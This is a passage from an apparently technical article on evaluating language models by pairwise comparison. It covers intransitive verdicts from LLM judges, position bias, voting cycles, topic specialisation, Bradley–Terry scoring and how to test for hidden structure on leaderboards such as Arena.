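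*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on AlpacaEval, a set of varied instructions with stored answers from many models. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo each judged every pair of answers twice in each order, and the paper averaged the results. It counted an average preference between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie. The table shows how often the three verdicts on an instruction were inconsistent, with and without the tie rule.

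| Three models compared | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo, no ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gaps throughout | 4.0% | 21.4% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| One strong model, two close ones | 6.0% | 22.5% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Two close models, one weak one | 4.0% | 22.9% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| All three close | 8.4% | 20.9% | 2.9% | 2.0% |

Most of the inconsistencies involve ties, as when a judge rates A and B as tied, and B and C as tied, but prefers A to C. That can happen if small differences add up. True cycles were rare for both judges.

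Position bias accounts for most of the remaining inconsistency. When all three models were close, the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, gave inconsistent verdicts on 68 instructions. On 67 of them, reversing the order of the answers changed at least one verdict. Asking the judge to reason before deciding made it less sensitive to order, but raised the number of instructions with inconsistent verdicts from 68 to 153.

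Nearly all of this averaged out over the whole set of instructions. Xu and colleagues found no cycle in the overall win rates among 20 models, though one appeared when they used a single verdict in random order instead of the four-verdict average. They did find milder discrepancies. For example, GPT-4-Turbo was level with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so a single ranking would predict that GPT-4-Turbo would also beat Claude 68% of the time. It won 72%. By the method above, the cyclic part is 11 points per pair and accounts for less than 1% of the squared gaps.

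Such discrepancies matter more when a benchmark compares every model with one fixed opponent, as AlpacaEval does. When each of the 20 models took a turn as the opponent, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. Comparing all the models with one another and fitting a Bradley–Terry model raised the rank correlation with Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%, after a correction for answer length.

Newer judges are not always more consistent. On long answers, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found cycles in 4.7% of GPT-4o's testable verdicts, 12.2% of Llama-4's and 15.3% of Gemini-2.5's. Coin tosses would produce 25%. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a language model's cycles come from a mixture of consistent rankings, each based on different values, rather than from one noisy ranking.

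A judge that produces no cycles can still be unreliable. If it picked a ranking at random on each run, it would never produce a cycle, but its ranking would usually change from one run to the next. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, therefore measured both cycles within a run and agreement between runs. Their AI judges ranked people in need of housing or emergency care. Llama produced the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings changed least from run to run.

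### Cycles from consistent voters

Voters can produce a cycle even if each voter is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet studied this paradox in the 18th century, and *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) applies it to language models. Suppose a third of voters rank the models A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two thirds of the votes. The same cycle could arise if these three rankings came from three kinds of prompt instead of three groups of voters.

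If every pair of models gets the same mix of prompts and voters, two thirds is also the highest the three win rates in this kind of cycle can average, because any one ranking can agree with at most two of the three results. The 70% cycle at the start would then require inconsistent voters, such as people who compare A and B on accuracy but A and C on length.

On Arena, a visitor sees only two answers to a prompt, so a single battle can't reveal a cycle. The limit can still help detect inconsistent judging there. A cycle stronger than 66.7% is evidence of it, but a weaker one could come from either cause.

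### Models can specialise without forming cycles

The lack of clear cycles on Arena does not mean that its models have the same strengths. Suppose three models have the following scores on three equally common kinds of prompt:

| Kind of prompt | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 100 | 0 | −100 |
| Verse | −100 | 100 | 0 |
| Advice | 0 | −100 | 100 |

A leads B by 100 points on code and advice but trails by 200 on verse. Over all prompts, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but the win rate in each pairing is only 50.7%, equivalent to a gap of about 5 points. The advantages and disadvantages nearly cancel out because win rates change almost in proportion to score gaps when the odds are near even. A test for cycles could easily miss this one, although a programmer who chose C instead of A would have a model 200 points weaker on code.

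Data on real models suggest that performance varies along several dimensions, though far fewer than there are topics. In *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion*, Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026) sorted 81,150 Arena votes on 30 models into 10 categories and fitted separate scores in each. Three patterns accounted for about 95% of the sum of the squared scores in the resulting table. One of them may be general ability, so the result does not imply three equally important skills.

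Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, compared 60 models on 44 scored tasks and found eight factors, including long-document comprehension, specialist knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. Two models with nearly equal Arena scores, 1,322 and 1,316, had clearly different profiles across these factors. For the 13 models that also had Arena scores, the average of the eight factors had a rank correlation of 0.73 with those scores. Precision and graduate-level reasoning were only weakly related to Arena scores, though 13 models are too few to say much about any one factor.

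### What a single score still measures

A Bradley–Terry score can be useful even when the model behind it is wrong. The fit chooses scores so that each entry's predicted number of wins equals its actual number:

sum of (battles × predicted win rate) = sum of (battles × actual win rate)

with both sums taken over the entry's opponents. If every pair has met equally often, this means that each entry's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. An entry with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against any given opponent, so the order by score must match the order by average win rate. This holds whether or not the results contain cycles.

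With balanced pairings, the top model is therefore the one that wins most often against a random opponent from the board, given the site's mix of prompts and voters. Voting theorists have long known ranking by average win rate as the Borda count. In the 70% cycle, all three models win half their battles, so their equal scores correctly reflect their average win rates but mispredict each individual matchup.

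The argument fails when the pairings are uneven. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the fit matches the true win rates as closely as it can, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. Suppose a site holds eight battles between A and B for every one between B and C and one between C and A. In the 70% cycle, the fit then puts A at 59 points, C at 0 and B at −59. If B and C met most often instead, B would come first and C last, even though the true win rates were the same. Tang and colleagues warn that uneven matchmaking can put competitors in the wrong order even when the true results contain no cycles.

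Arena's reweighting of battles should reduce this problem, but it can't supply results for pairs that never met, such as a new model and one that the site retired years ago.

Even with balanced pairings, a model's average win rate depends on which other models are on the board. If the site adds an exact copy of B to the 70% cycle, A's average win rate rises to 56.7% because A now has two opponents it usually beats. C's falls to 43.3%, and B's stays at 50%. A developer could therefore decide which of its rivals ranks higher by listing several settings of one model.

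An average score also doesn't suit every user. In the votes that Li and colleagues analysed, technical coding made up 23.5% of battles and mathematics 8.1%, so an overall score depends much more on coding. For someone with mathematics problems, the relevant figure is the 109-point gap on mathematics, where Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Claude Opus 4 about 65% of the time.

Separate scores for each category would help such users but would be noisier, because each score uses fewer votes. Li and colleagues reduce the noise by assuming a few patterns explain the scores in all categories, so votes in one category help estimate scores in the others. With 20% of their data, scoring each category separately gave errors about 1.2 times as large as this method's. With only 2%, or 1,623 votes, the errors were 5.5 times as large.

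### Testing whether luck is hidden structure

One test is to give the same two models the same prompts again, with new answers and new voters. In the example where A wins 70% of battles on code and B wins 70% on verse, two votes agree 50% of the time when they come from different random prompts and 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²) when they come from the same prompt. About 300 prompts with two votes each would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Repeating prompts is an inefficient way to improve scores, as calculated earlier, but this experiment is small.

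The answers have to be new, because two people who vote on the same texts may agree only because one model happened to write a bad answer. Comparing results from old and new answers would show how much of the agreement comes from the particular answers and how much from the models themselves.

A test for cycles needs more votes. The researcher should choose three models in advance, have each pair meet equally often on the same mix of prompts, and add up the gaps around the loop. If the cyclic part is 10 points per pair, detecting it with 80% probability takes about 3,200 decisive battles per pair. A researcher who instead searched an existing leaderboard for its most striking cycle would need to correct for the number of groups searched, because chance alone produces many cycles.

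The broadest check is to compare how well two models predict votes left out of the fit. One model gives each entry a single score, and the other adds topics or cyclic effects. Votes that share a prompt or a visitor should stay together in either the fitting data or the test data. Otherwise the richer model could do better by learning the quirks of particular prompts or people.

If the richer model predicts better, some of what looked like luck was structure. If it doesn't, the structure may be absent, or there may be too little data to estimate it. Even a model given the exact size of a 10-point cyclic effect would need about 38,000 held-out votes for an 80% chance of showing a significant improvement. Topic effects are more promising to look for because a few patterns can describe them, while cycles can require a separate number for almost every pair.
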